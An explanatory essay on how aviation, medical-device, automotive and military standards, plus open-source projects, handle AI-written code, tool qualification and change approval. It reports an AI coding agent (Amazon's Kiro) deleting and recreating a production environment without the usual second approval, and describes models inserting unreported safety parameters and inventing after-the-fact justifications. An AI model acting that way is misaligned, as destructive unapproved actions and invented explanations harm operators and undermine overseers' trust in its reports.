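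The developer must send derived requirements to the engineers who assess the whole system's safety, because a programmer may not know what depends on them. Those engineers might know that this altimeter often loses its signal for three seconds over rough ground, so going silent after two seconds could remove the warning when the crew need it. They could ask for a longer wait or a separate fault light. Under DO-178C, they should also reply to the developer. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) advises the agency's certification engineers to look for explicit feedback on derived requirements, which DO-178B had left open to interpretation.

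An AI model can easily create a derived requirement without anyone noticing. A model asked to write code that reads an altimeter may well include a timeout, because sensible code for reading a sensor usually has one. The line looks competent, but if the model sets the timeout to two seconds without reporting it, nobody has decided that two seconds is safe, and nobody sends the number to the safety engineers.

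Human programmers also pick numbers without reporting them. But a programmer who types a number has at least one chance to consider where it should come from, while someone who accepts 300 generated lines may never look at the numbers in them.

Structural coverage catches only some of these choices. If the timeout has its own branch of code, requirements-based tests won't reach that branch, and the gap will lead the developer to the missing requirement. But if the two seconds is a setting in the line that reads the altimeter, every test runs that line and the coverage report shows no gap. To find the setting, a reviewer has to trace each number, default and error response to a requirement. A developer could require the model to list them, but the reviewer would still need to check the list against the code.

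### Medical devices, weapons and websites

IEC 62304 includes a similar chain for medical devices but sets no target for structural coverage. The manufacturer writes requirements for the software and tests the finished system against them. For Class B and C software, the manufacturer also tests how the parts work together and traces each hazardous situation to the software that could cause it, the safeguard against it and the test that shows the safeguard works. An infusion pump's manufacturer might link the risk of an overdose to a faulty weight conversion, then to a maximum-dose limit, then to the test of that limit. An assessor can follow the hazard through to that test, although the code that enforces the limit may get less scrutiny than Level A would require.

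The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) adds validation, which means evidence that the software meets its users' needs and suits its intended use. The horn with the 500-foot limit could pass verification but fail validation. The guidance ties the amount of testing to how critical the software is. It also accepts that testing has limits and recommends other kinds of verification, but the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) criticised the guidance for not specifying which kinds.

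When a manufacturer changes its software, the FDA expects it to examine the effect on the whole program and repeat enough tests to show that the parts it did not mean to change still work. This matters because maintenance can introduce defects. The council reports that, of 3,140 medical-device recalls the FDA studied from 1992 to 1998, the agency attributed 242 to faulty software, and in 192 of those, almost 80%, the defect was introduced during maintenance. The original author's skill could not have prevented those recalls if somebody else introduced the defect later.

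The US military tests a weapon system in two stages. In developmental testing, the programme office and its contractors check whether the system meets its specification and fix the faults they find. In operational testing, a separate military test organisation gives the system to ordinary troops in realistic conditions and judges whether they can do their job with it. For major programmes, the law bars the contractor's employees from the operational test unless they would also operate or support the system in combat.

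An incident in the National Research Council's report suggests that the second stage can reveal dangers that a test against the specification would miss. A soldier calling in a strike saw a low-battery warning on a targeting device, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device was designed to reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change, so it sent the soldier's location as the target. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The device would have passed a test against its specification, since the reset was intentional. A realistic exercise could have revealed the danger if the testers had thought to have a battery run out halfway through the mission.

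An ordinary web team has no outside authority to satisfy. Its requirement may be a paragraph in a task-tracking system, and the programmer usually fills in the missing details while writing the code. A server runs the automated tests on every pull request and can block the change if one fails. Many teams also require the tests to run a minimum share of the code's statements, often around 80%. Few teams write low-level requirements, so nothing marks which lines of code implement a derived requirement. The team instead expects to find many wrong choices soon after release. Relying on this is reasonable for a page layout, but less so for a rule that deletes inactive accounts, since users may not notice the mistake until they need the data.

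### Evidence that the checks work

The best evidence for the aviation process is aviation's safety record. The National Research Council found that people in the field thought highly of certification, and that many credited it with keeping software-related incidents to a handful. Medical devices had a worse safety record, and their software generally did not have to meet uniform standards or be certified.

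The council did not accept the record as proof that every DO-178B activity was necessary or worth its cost. Aircraft also have trained crews, backup systems and designs that manufacturers change cautiously, and any of these could explain part of the difference. The computer scientist John Rushby (2016) wrote in a presentation that "we don't really know why DO-178B worked", which made it hard to predict whether it would keep working as development methods changed.

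The standard does not explain why meeting its objectives should be enough. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed its reasoning, they found several steps with no stated reason why the evidence was sufficient, and could write only that meeting the objectives sufficed for the given level. This matters for AI-written code because if nobody knows why a check works, it is impossible to tell whether it depends on the code having a human author.

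Some evidence suggests that the most expensive checks add little. The National Research Council cites German and Mooney (2001), who compared software certified to Levels A and B and found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies. Software at both levels still had many serious safety-related defects. The council took this as evidence against MC/DC, which it considered the main difference between the levels. But Level A also requires more independent checking, so the finding is evidence against that as well.

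In a survey the council also cites, 59% of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors, and another 12% said it never did. Three-quarters considered its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen also report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers considered the requirement difficult and exorbitantly expensive.

MC/DC may still be useful despite these answers. Developers who know that someone will measure their tests may write better ones from the start, leaving fewer errors for the measurement to reveal. A check that rarely finds anything can also be worthwhile if one missed error could destroy an aircraft. But the answers are a good reason not to treat a high coverage score as proof of safety, particularly when an AI model can easily raise the score by generating tests.

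Security certification can miss serious vulnerabilities. Microsoft put Windows 2000 through an independent security evaluation that took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. For Windows Server 2003, its engineers instead began by analysing likely attacks and running tools that search source code for errors. According to the National Research Council, Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities even before it was certified. The Windows 2000 evaluators had mainly examined documents about security features and did not look for the coding mistakes that caused many of the vulnerabilities.

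The council therefore recommended that developers make explicit claims about what their software will do, and support each claim with evidence about that particular product. A pump manufacturer might claim that no single software fault can cause a dose above the maximum, then present the tests and analysis that show it. A good development process would still matter, for instance to prove that the pump runs the version that was tested. But the council did not consider a good process sufficient evidence, because even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

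Littlewood and Strigini suggested in a 2011 article that process evidence, such as careful reviews and tests, is better understood as raising the probability that a program has no dangerous fault at all. This evidence cannot establish that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours, but a program without such a fault will not fail however long it runs. Nobody has collected much data, however, on how often a given process produces a program like this. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that there was little hard evidence for the recommended practices even after decades of use.

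Most of this evidence predates AI coding tools. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a good record proves little, even when the process stays the same. If a method has succeeded on all 20 of its previous projects, and there was no earlier reason to trust or doubt it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is 21 in 22, or about 95%. That is far too low for flight controls, and it holds only if the new project resembles the old ones. Replacing human programmers with a model weakens that resemblance, as does replacing the model with a newer version a few months later.

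The National Research Council also cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors accounted for only 3% of the failures caused by software developers' mistakes. Mistakes in requirements were a much larger problem. Who or what writes the code could still matter, because the share may be small partly because existing checks catch most coding errors. It could rise if AI tools produced more errors than reviewers and testers could handle.

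### Steps that need someone who can explain

Much of this work does not depend on whether a human wrote the code. A coverage tool, for example, counts the same lines whoever wrote them. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* summarises DO-178C as requiring records that are unambiguous, traceable to their origins and checkable "by a person or tool". The standard also lets developers propose alternatives to the activities it describes, if the certification authority approves.

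Other steps depend on someone knowing why the code is written as it is. The author has to recognise a derived requirement to report it. When coverage reveals an untested branch, someone has to know whether it handles a rare emergency or is left over from an earlier draft, because deleting emergency handling could be dangerous. According to Johnson's *Software Development*, DO-178B also required the design description to give the reasons for decisions that trace to safety-related system requirements.

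When an engineer asks a model why it wrote code a certain way, the model may invent a plausible reason only when asked, as people sometimes do. The engineer should therefore treat the explanation as a claim to check. For example, a model might say that a two-second altimeter timeout balances brief signal losses against outdated readings, even if it did not consider that altimeter when it wrote the code. To check whether two seconds is suitable, the engineer would need to find out how long the altimeter's signal losses last and how far the aircraft can descend in that time.

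The check takes longer than reading the explanation, and someone has to do it for every safety-related choice the model made. The check is easier if engineers set the timeout before the model writes any code, because the timeout is then a requirement that a tester can write a test for. But setting it first also reduces the time the model saves, since deciding what the software should do in unusual situations is a large part of the work.

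## What the rules say about who or what wrote the code

DO-178C has no rule about AI authors, but it has one about tools, the programs that engineers use to develop or check software. A language model that writes or reviews airborne code is such a tool. Developers may use almost any tool if they check what it produces. To rely on its output unchecked, they must first qualify it, which means giving the certification authority evidence that the tool does that particular job dependably. DO-330, a companion standard from 2011, specifies the evidence required.

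### When a tool needs qualification

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper with no official force, states that a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires. Compilers, which turn source code into machine code, typically don't need qualification because the developer tests the resulting program. By the same reasoning, a model that writes source code doesn't need it if the developer verifies the code independently of the model.

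For tools that do need qualification, DO-178C has three criteria based on what a mistake by the tool could do:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so they could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers checking tools whose results the developer also uses as a reason to skip other work.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could only fail to detect an error, such as a program that checks whether code follows the project's coding rules.

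Suppose a tool reports that a program can never divide by zero. If the team relies only on that report, criterion 3 applies. If the team also drops its tests of how the program handles division by zero, criterion 2 applies. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that DO-178C uses several overlapping checks to catch errors, and that a criterion 2 tool in effect removes one.

The criterion and the software's level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table follows *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA's guidance on airborne software.

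| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives, five more than DO-178C sets for Level A flight software itself. TQL-5 has only 14, and the developer needs no records of how the tool was built. On a Level A project, the rules would apply to a language model as follows.

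| What the model does | Who checks the result | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Writes source code | Engineers review and test all of it | None |
| Writes source code | Nobody compares it with the design | TQL-1 |
| Turns an engineer's test cases into test procedures | Nobody | TQL-5 |
| Checks code against the coding rules | Nobody repeats the check | TQL-5 |
| Reports that the code cannot divide by zero, so the team drops related tests | Nobody repeats the analysis | TQL-4 |

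A model could therefore write all the code in a flight-control computer without being qualified, while a model that only reviews code would need qualification as soon as engineers relied on its results. This supports the view that checks matter more than authorship. It also limits how much time a model can save, because the developer still has to do all the verification.

Qualifying a model at TQL-1 seems infeasible. DO-330 resembles DO-178C, so the developer would need requirements, a design and tests for the tool itself, and nobody can trace a model's billions of numerical settings to requirements. TQL-5 seems more realistic, since the developer mainly has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so in its working environment. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that a TQL-5 plan should address how to ensure determinism, which means that the tool gives the same output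 whenever it receives the same input in the same environment.

In the presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argued that AI results don't fit the qualification process well because they are approximate and not deterministic. Charrier also asked whether anyone could estimate how often a model misses errors or raises false alarms, and concluded that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes.

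Determinism may be the easier problem, because a team can keep one version of a model on its own computers and remove most of the randomness from its answers. The answers are then repeatable but not necessarily correct. The team could estimate how often the model misses errors by planting some in sample code. If the model caught 300 in a row, the team could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 errors of that kind. However, real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, and the team would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

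Authorship matters even less for code inside checking tools. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, if a developer builds a tool that needs TQL-1 to TQL-4, the programs that help build it also need qualification when nobody verifies their output. TQL-5 has no such requirement. An engineer could ask a model to write a coding-rule checker, never read the code, and qualify the checker by testing. The engineer could do the same with a checker written by a human. Relying on testing is a weak point in either case, because the tests cover only the situations the engineer thought of.

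### Confidence in tools for cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, treats confidence in a tool as a matter of degree. The developer first decides whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle or leave one undetected. If it could, the developer rates the chance of preventing or detecting the malfunction.

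| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence of preventing or detecting this | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 | None |
| Yes | High | 1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | 2 | Required |
| Yes | Lower | 3 | Required |

The developer can qualify a tool by showing a record of successful use, assessing how its maker developed it, testing it, or showing that its maker followed a safety standard. For the most safety-critical parts of a vehicle, ISO 26262 favours the last two methods. A record of use counts only for the version that was used, so it helps little with a model that its vendor replaces every few months.

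A coding model can introduce errors, so its level depends on how well the developer would catch them. A carmaker that thoroughly reviews and tests all the code can argue for level 1, but it has to consider the kinds of errors the model makes. Reviewers and tests may reliably catch a misplaced bracket and still miss a sensible-looking timeout value that the model made up. Authorship therefore affects the level, even though ISO 26262 has no rule about AI authors.

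*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, takes a similar approach to language models in safety-critical engineering. It classifies each use by the model's autonomy, its impact and its "artifact observability", roughly how easily people can inspect what the model produced. Impact and observability resemble the two questions in ISO 26262. Autonomy helps separate a model that suggests one function to an engineer from an agent that edits 40 files overnight.

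Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without suitable safeguards. They also examine why engineers trust these tools too much or reject them without good reason. Trust matters to the ISO 26262 rating because it can change after the developer's assessment. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 model-written changes may read the next one less carefully, and a high rating for error detection would then be out of date.

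### Is AI-written code SOUP?

IEC 62304 has separate rules for software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for the device, such as an open-source library, and previously developed software without adequate development records. A manufacturer must record the name and version of each SOUP item. For Class B and C software, the manufacturer must also specify what each item has to do and check any published list of its known faults.

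AI-written code is better read as new code than as "software of unknown provenance", so the full process for its class applies. The name fits, because nobody can say which training examples shaped a given routine, but the definition covers software that is already generally available or was developed earlier without adequate records. If a model writes a new weight-conversion routine for an infusion pump, neither condition is met, and the manufacturer can document the routine's requirements, design, review and tests in the usual way.

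Calling AI-written code SOUP could weaken the controls. Class C requires a detailed design for every unit the manufacturer develops, but a manufacturer usually can't produce one for somebody else's finished library. If AI-written code counted as SOUP, a company could avoid designing a dose calculation in detail by having a model write it. The new code would also have no published fault list, so one of the main SOUP checks would find nothing.

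Some AI-written code can still be SOUP. If a contractor delivered code last year and kept no requirements or test records, the code meets the definition whether a person or a model wrote it. If a model adds an open-source library to the program, the library is SOUP too, and the manufacturer has to notice it to list it. Known faults are harder to catch if the model copies part of a library without naming it, because the manufacturer would then have no reason to look up the library's faults, even if one was in the copied lines.

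IEC 62304 also requires manufacturers of Class B and C software to control development tools that could affect the product, for example by recording which version of a compiler they used. For AI-written code, the same approach would mean recording the model, its version and its settings. This is straightforward for a model on the manufacturer's own computers, but harder for an online service that its vendor can update without notice.

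### What regulators have added

EASA has come closest to addressing AI-written code. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied the principle behind DO-330 to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

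EASA offered the paper as a contribution to international discussion, not as a rule. The paper doesn't mention coding tools by name, but its wording is broad enough to cover them. It also warns that simply placing a human in the loop of an AI system is not enough. That applies to Charrier's proposal as well, since a person who approves code without understanding it adds little protection.

More rules may follow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools among the agency's areas of work for 2024 to 2027, but most of EASA's proposals concern AI inside aviation products and services. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules proposed in November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI for later. EASA (2026) then consulted until August on a concept paper that adds reinforcement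 learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

The FAA does not appear to have published guidance on AI-written airborne code. Its *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells manufacturers to satisfy all the objectives for the software's level, including those in DO-330 where they apply. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied only to the agency's own employees and contractors. It replaced *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024), which made users responsible for what they generated and required human review of all AI output. Neither notice set certification rules for aircraft manufacturers.

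FAA-sponsored research also concentrates on AI inside the aircraft. Paul, Prince and colleagues studied a hypothetical system in which neural networks use camera images to help keep a landing aircraft on the runway's centre line (*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, 2026). They treated the system as Level A and argued that existing standards may not be adequate for such systems.

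The FDA's 2002 validation guidance is more relevant to AI-written code than its 2026 discussion paper because the guidance covers both the software in devices and the software manufacturers use to design or make them. The US military's MIL-STD-882E predates AI coding tools. None of these documents settles how to treat AI-written code, but the FDA or the military may have given manufacturers or contractors more specific instructions elsewhere.

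Standards committees are also working on the problem. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that a draft standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until there are accepted rules, aviation authorities will have to handle AI tools project by project. The manufacturer states in its certification plan which tools need qualification and why, and the authority can disagree.

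### Open-source projects that restrict AI contributions

Some volunteer projects have made rules based on authorship. In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, prohibited contributions made with the help of AI language tools. In May 2024, the NetBSD operating system project began to presume that model-generated code was "tainted" and to require its core team's written approval before anyone could add it. QEMU adopted its near-total ban in 2025.

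All three left room for exceptions or changes. Gentoo's council could reconsider if a tool avoided the concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD's core team could approve individual contributions, and QEMU's contributors could ask for an exception.

Debian, another Linux distribution, rejected a ban in August 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* that Debian's developers ranked eight proposals. The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed Debian's Social Contract, its founding statement of principles, and it fell well short. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors must review, test and correct a model's output before submitting it, and Debian encourages but does not require them to disclose AI help. Just over 130 of roughly 1,000 eligible developers voted, so the result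 may not reflect what most of them think.

The Linux kernel, by contrast, expects contributors to disclose AI assistance with an "Assisted-by" tag. Debian forbids contributors to send confidential material, unpublished security bugs or passwords to an outside AI service without authorisation. It also requires anyone planning a mass of automated contributions to discuss them first and name someone who will answer for the results.

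Copyright was QEMU's main reason for its ban. Contributors to QEMU certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. A model may reproduce code from its training data that has a different licence, without the user's knowledge. QEMU's maintainers therefore doubted that contributors could honestly certify a model's output. Better testing would not solve this, because working code can still infringe copyright.

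Defenders of a more permissive policy can reply that people also copy code without saying so, and that projects already rely on contributors' word about where their code came from. Debian applies its existing licensing rules to AI-assisted work and takes no position on whether anyone can hold copyright in AI output. Debian's approach is reasonable if infringement is rare. But if a court later found that infringement was widespread, a project would need to find and replace the affected code. The Linux kernel's tags would help find it, while Debian's voluntary disclosure could leave many contributions unmarked.

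Reviewers' time is another concern. Someone who spent a weekend writing a patch, a proposed edit to the code, had a reason to make sure it was worth submitting. With a model, the same person might produce ten in an evening, and volunteers would still have to read them all. Mitch Ashley, an analyst whom Smith quotes, agrees with Debian's decision to put the obligation on people but thinks its shortage of reviewers is a harder problem. Requiring contributors to review their own submissions reduces the burden only if they comply.

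Opponents of bans answer that maintainers often cannot tell who used AI, so a ban may drive away honest contributors while others hide their use of it. Smith makes the same point about companies, where staff may use prohibited tools anyway. But a ban can save time even if maintainers cannot enforce it fully. It discourages people who respect the rules from submitting AI-generated patches, and it lets a maintainer reject an openly AI-generated patch without spending an hour explaining its faults. Limits on the number of submissions would reduce the workload more directly, and would also cover people who send too many poor patches they wrote themselves.

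Gentoo's concern about quality is less justified than it was in 2024, because models have become much better at programming. A project can also judge quality directly by testing contributions, but it cannot test whether a copyright holder's permission is missing.

Some volunteer projects ban AI-written code, while aviation, which has much stricter safety rules, does not. The difference makes sense given who has to do the checking. An aircraft manufacturer must produce the evidence for its software at its own expense before the authority approves it. A volunteer project often receives code from strangers, and its members review it in their free time. If the project cannot demand enough evidence from contributors, refusing a whole category of code is an easy substitute. Companies can require more from their own staff, as Amazon did with its disputed rule on who must sign off AI-assisted changes.

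### Who answers for a faulty product

Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for faults, but the manufacturer of a regulated product cannot do so as easily. Under EASA's guidance, the company that applies for approval is responsible for carrying out the planned work and producing evidence that the software meets its objectives. An AI model cannot apply for approval or answer the agency's questions. If a model's code fails, the applicant is in the same position as if a subcontractor had written it.

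The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so people injured by faulty software may also seek compensation. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, so the basic claim is the same whether a person or a model introduced the defect. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

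In the United States, product liability is mainly governed by state law, but federal approval can limit claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. A patient may still be able to sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. In such a suit, records of how the company reviewed and tested AI-written code could become important evidence.

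Military contractors have a different defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a contractor from claims over a design defect if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

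If a coding error made a weapon depart from its specification, the contractor would fail the second condition regardless of who or what wrote the code. The third condition works less well for AI-written code because it covers only dangers the contractor knows about. A contractor that never studied a model's output might have fewer dangers to report than one that examined it carefully.

A manufacturer that pays compensation could try to recover the money from the AI vendor. The result would depend largely on their contract, and vendors commonly limit their liability in their standard terms and tell customers to check the output. A small device maker probably could not negotiate much better terms with a large AI company.

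Responsibility can be less clear inside the manufacturer. *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (Bulda and Degtiarenko, 2026), written by two employees of a software-testing firm, cites a survey of 200 technology leaders about AI-generated code. The answers suggested that the blame for a serious failure could fall on the developer who submitted the code, the chief technology officer or anyone in between. The law can hold the company responsible without resolving that disagreement, but an engineer who is unsure whether a release is safe needs to know who has the authority to stop it.

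## How changes are approved

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to assess, approve and record proposed changes. It establishes in advance who can stop a release. The steps are much the same in every sector. Someone requests a change, engineers work out what else it could affect, a person with authority approves it, the team repeats the tests that the engineers identified as necessary, and the organisation records what it did and why. Organisations in regulated sectors often approve a change twice, before work begins and again before the result goes into use. Sectors differ most in whether anyone outside the company has to agree.

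Suppose an engineer finds out why the faulty unit-conversion routine sometimes returned a number unconverted. The routine stores a yes-or-no value, called a flag, that records whether the current number is already in metric units, and after a restart the flag wrongly starts as "yes". An AI model proposes a one-word fix that makes it start as "no".

The fix is right for a newly entered number but wrong for a saved one. If an infusion pump restarts with a patient's weight saved as 70 kg, the repaired routine will treat the 70 as pounds and convert it to about 32 kg. The patient then gets less than half the intended dose. A reviewer who reads only the edited line will miss this, because the problem is in another part of the program that uses the routine. Engineers look for such effects in a change impact analysis.

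### Minor and major changes to aircraft

When a manufacturer changes software that the FAA approved under an older edition of DO-178, the FAA's circular AC 20-115D calls for a change impact analysis. The manufacturer determines the extent of the change, what it affects, and which verification will show that the software still performs its function. It then does that verification and gives the FAA a written summary of the analysis.

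The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what the analysis should include. The analysis starts from a specific released version, describes the problem reports that the change will fix, and covers any effects on requirements, design, code, hardware and configuration data. It also covers unedited parts that the change affects, such as the pump's saved weight in the example.

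The same list includes changes to development tools, including a new version or a new use of an existing tool. A team that starts using a coding model, or moves to a newer one, would therefore have a change to analyse before the model edited any flight software. The list is only advice, but it is one of the few parts of aviation's change procedure that address how engineers produce code.

The manufacturer also has to classify the change. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change under US rules as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it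 affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has complied. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* defines a minor change in almost the same way under European law.

A one-word edit can be a major change. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* classes a change as major if it alters the executable code of Level A or B software whose failure effect is major or worse, except for some changes that only vary a parameter's value. The fix to the flight-control computer would be major under this guidance. The US wording is more open to dispute. A manufacturer could argue that restoring the intended behaviour has no appreciable effect, though that argument would be weak for a computer that gets the airspeed wrong after a restart.

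The company that holds an aircraft's certificate classifies its own design changes, according to the FAA's draft policy *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*. The policy, which implements part of the law Congress passed in 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes, would stop companies from classifying a change as minor if it materially altered the safety-critical information they had given the agency. That information includes the functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS did.

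The FAA approves a major change either directly or through people it has authorised, who may work for the manufacturer. Before approval, engineers would repeat the tests of every function that uses the airspeed, add a test that restarts the computer in flight, and measure structural coverage again for the code they changed. They can keep earlier results for the rest of the program if the impact analysis justifies it.

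A series of small changes is harder to control. Under US rules, the FAA considers a change together with all previous relevant design changes when deciding whether it is "significant". If it is, the manufacturer generally has to meet current airworthiness requirements instead of older ones. The rule that separates minor from major changes does not require earlier changes to be counted, so unless the manufacturer adds up an agent's small edits, their combined effect may get no outside review.

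### When a medical device needs a new submission

Infusion pumps usually reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turns this into a series of questions, which come down to these:

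1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, no new submission is necessary.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, no new submission is necessary.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that existing safeguards do not control? If so, the manufacturer should submit.
4. Does it require a new or modified safeguard against significant harm? If so, the manufacturer should submit.
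5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that the intended use depends on? If so, the manufacturer should submit.

The manufacturer answers these questions itself. If it concludes that it need not submit, it keeps a written justification, which an FDA inspector may read later. It must still review, verify and approve the design change before implementing it, as required by ISO 13485, an international standard that the FDA's quality rules have incorporated since February 2026.

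The one-word fix to the pump appears to qualify under the second question, so a manager at the company could approve it without FDA clearance. If the engineers instead discover the problem with saved weights and add a check that rejects an implausible weight after a restart, they have added a new safeguard against serious harm, and the company probably needs a new 510(k). The one-word fix should not qualify for the exemption because it creates a new hazard, but a company that overlooked the hazard would answer the question wrongly and could release the worse fix sooner than the better one.

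Either version needs tests of weights that a nurse enters before and after a restart, tests of saved weights, and repeat tests of the dose calculation. To guard against gradual drift, the FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each change with the device it last cleared, not just with the previous release. Forty small edits since the last clearance therefore count together, which protects against a fast coding agent better than aviation's test for minor changes does.

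### Approving a set of changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes that would otherwise each need a submission. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022. The agency's guidance for devices that contain AI divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The law also covers devices without AI, so a pump manufacturer could in principle use a plan for ordinary software.

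For example, the plan might let the pump accept weights from new models of hospital scale, provided that 10,000 test readings are all within 0.1 kg of the true value. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, the company would not need to ask again before adding a scale that passed. It could not use the plan to add a scale that failed. The device must also remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

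This arrangement suits AI-written code because the FDA approves the test before anyone writes the code, so it makes no difference who writes it. But the people who set the test have to foresee how the code might fail. A new scale could pass all 10,000 readings and still send the previous patient's weight if a nurse presses a button too early.

Aviation has had a similar idea for longer. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), which the agency replaced in 2018, described software that an airline could modify within approved limits without involving the certification authority again. The manufacturer had to protect the rest of the system from any change the airline made, without relying on the airline to be careful. If a modification affected safety margins or the crew's workload, the FAA required ordinary design approval.

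An airline could safely let an AI model edit such software if the protection worked as intended. Under the guidelines, testing each setting over its full range was generally not enough when settings interacted, because two individually safe values could be unsafe together, so the manufacturer normally had to verify particular sets of values. The same problem could arise under a medical plan that authorised several changes, each tested separately.

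### Authority to operate and military software

A US military information system needs an authority to operate (ATO), a senior official's decision to accept the cybersecurity risk of running it. The programme selects and installs security controls, assessors test them, and the official considers the weaknesses that remain. An ATO commonly lasts up to three years, during which the programme assesses how each change affects security. A small fix can usually go ahead under the existing ATO, while a significant change goes back to the official.

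With a continuous ATO, the official approves the way a team builds and monitors its software instead of reconsidering the system every few years. A February 2022 Pentagon memo set three conditions: continuous monitoring of the security controls, active defence against attacks, and a secure software supply chain. Changes that pass the approved checks can enter service without a new signature, but the official can withdraw the authorisation if the team stops meeting the conditions. In September 2025, the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace slower, paper-based practice. It also aims for constant authorisation based on real-time monitoring.

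Programmes that buy and update software through the software acquisition pathway are expected to deliver a first usable version within about a year of initial funding and new releases at least annually. In March 2025, the defence secretary made the pathway the preferred route for software in both business systems and weapons. Programmes on this route release changes more often, but they still have to test them and control hazards.

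An ATO covers security, so a fire-control system with a valid continuous ATO could still aim 856 m too far. The programme needs a separate safety decision under MIL-STD-882E. For a weapon that aims and fires by itself, engineers would repeat the affected parts of the work required for criticality index 1, and an official would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

| | Flight-control computer | Infusion pump | Fire-control system |
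|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the route | Any appreciable effect on airworthiness | Whether the fix only restores the cleared specification | Effects on security and, separately, on safety |
| Who approves the fix | The FAA or its authorised representatives, if the change is major | The manufacturer; the FDA too if the fix needs a new 510(k) | The authorising official, if the existing ATO does not cover it; another official accepts the safety risk |
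| What engineers retest | Restart in flight and functions that use airspeed | New and saved weights after a restart, and the dose calculation | Aim at different ranges after a restart, and affected security controls |
| What stays on file | Impact analysis, test results and compliance data | Risk analysis, test results and the reason for not submitting | Security assessment, hazard analysis and risk acceptance |

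An AI model's fix would go through the same steps as an engineer's. But a company that also asked the model to write the impact analysis could lose much of the benefit, because a model that overlooked saved weights in the fix might also omit them from the analysis.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

Consumer firms write their own approval rules, so they can change them within days of a failure. Amazon did this after Cost Explorer, a service that shows cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one of the company's 39 cloud regions in December 2025.

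The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption. Four people familiar with it told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

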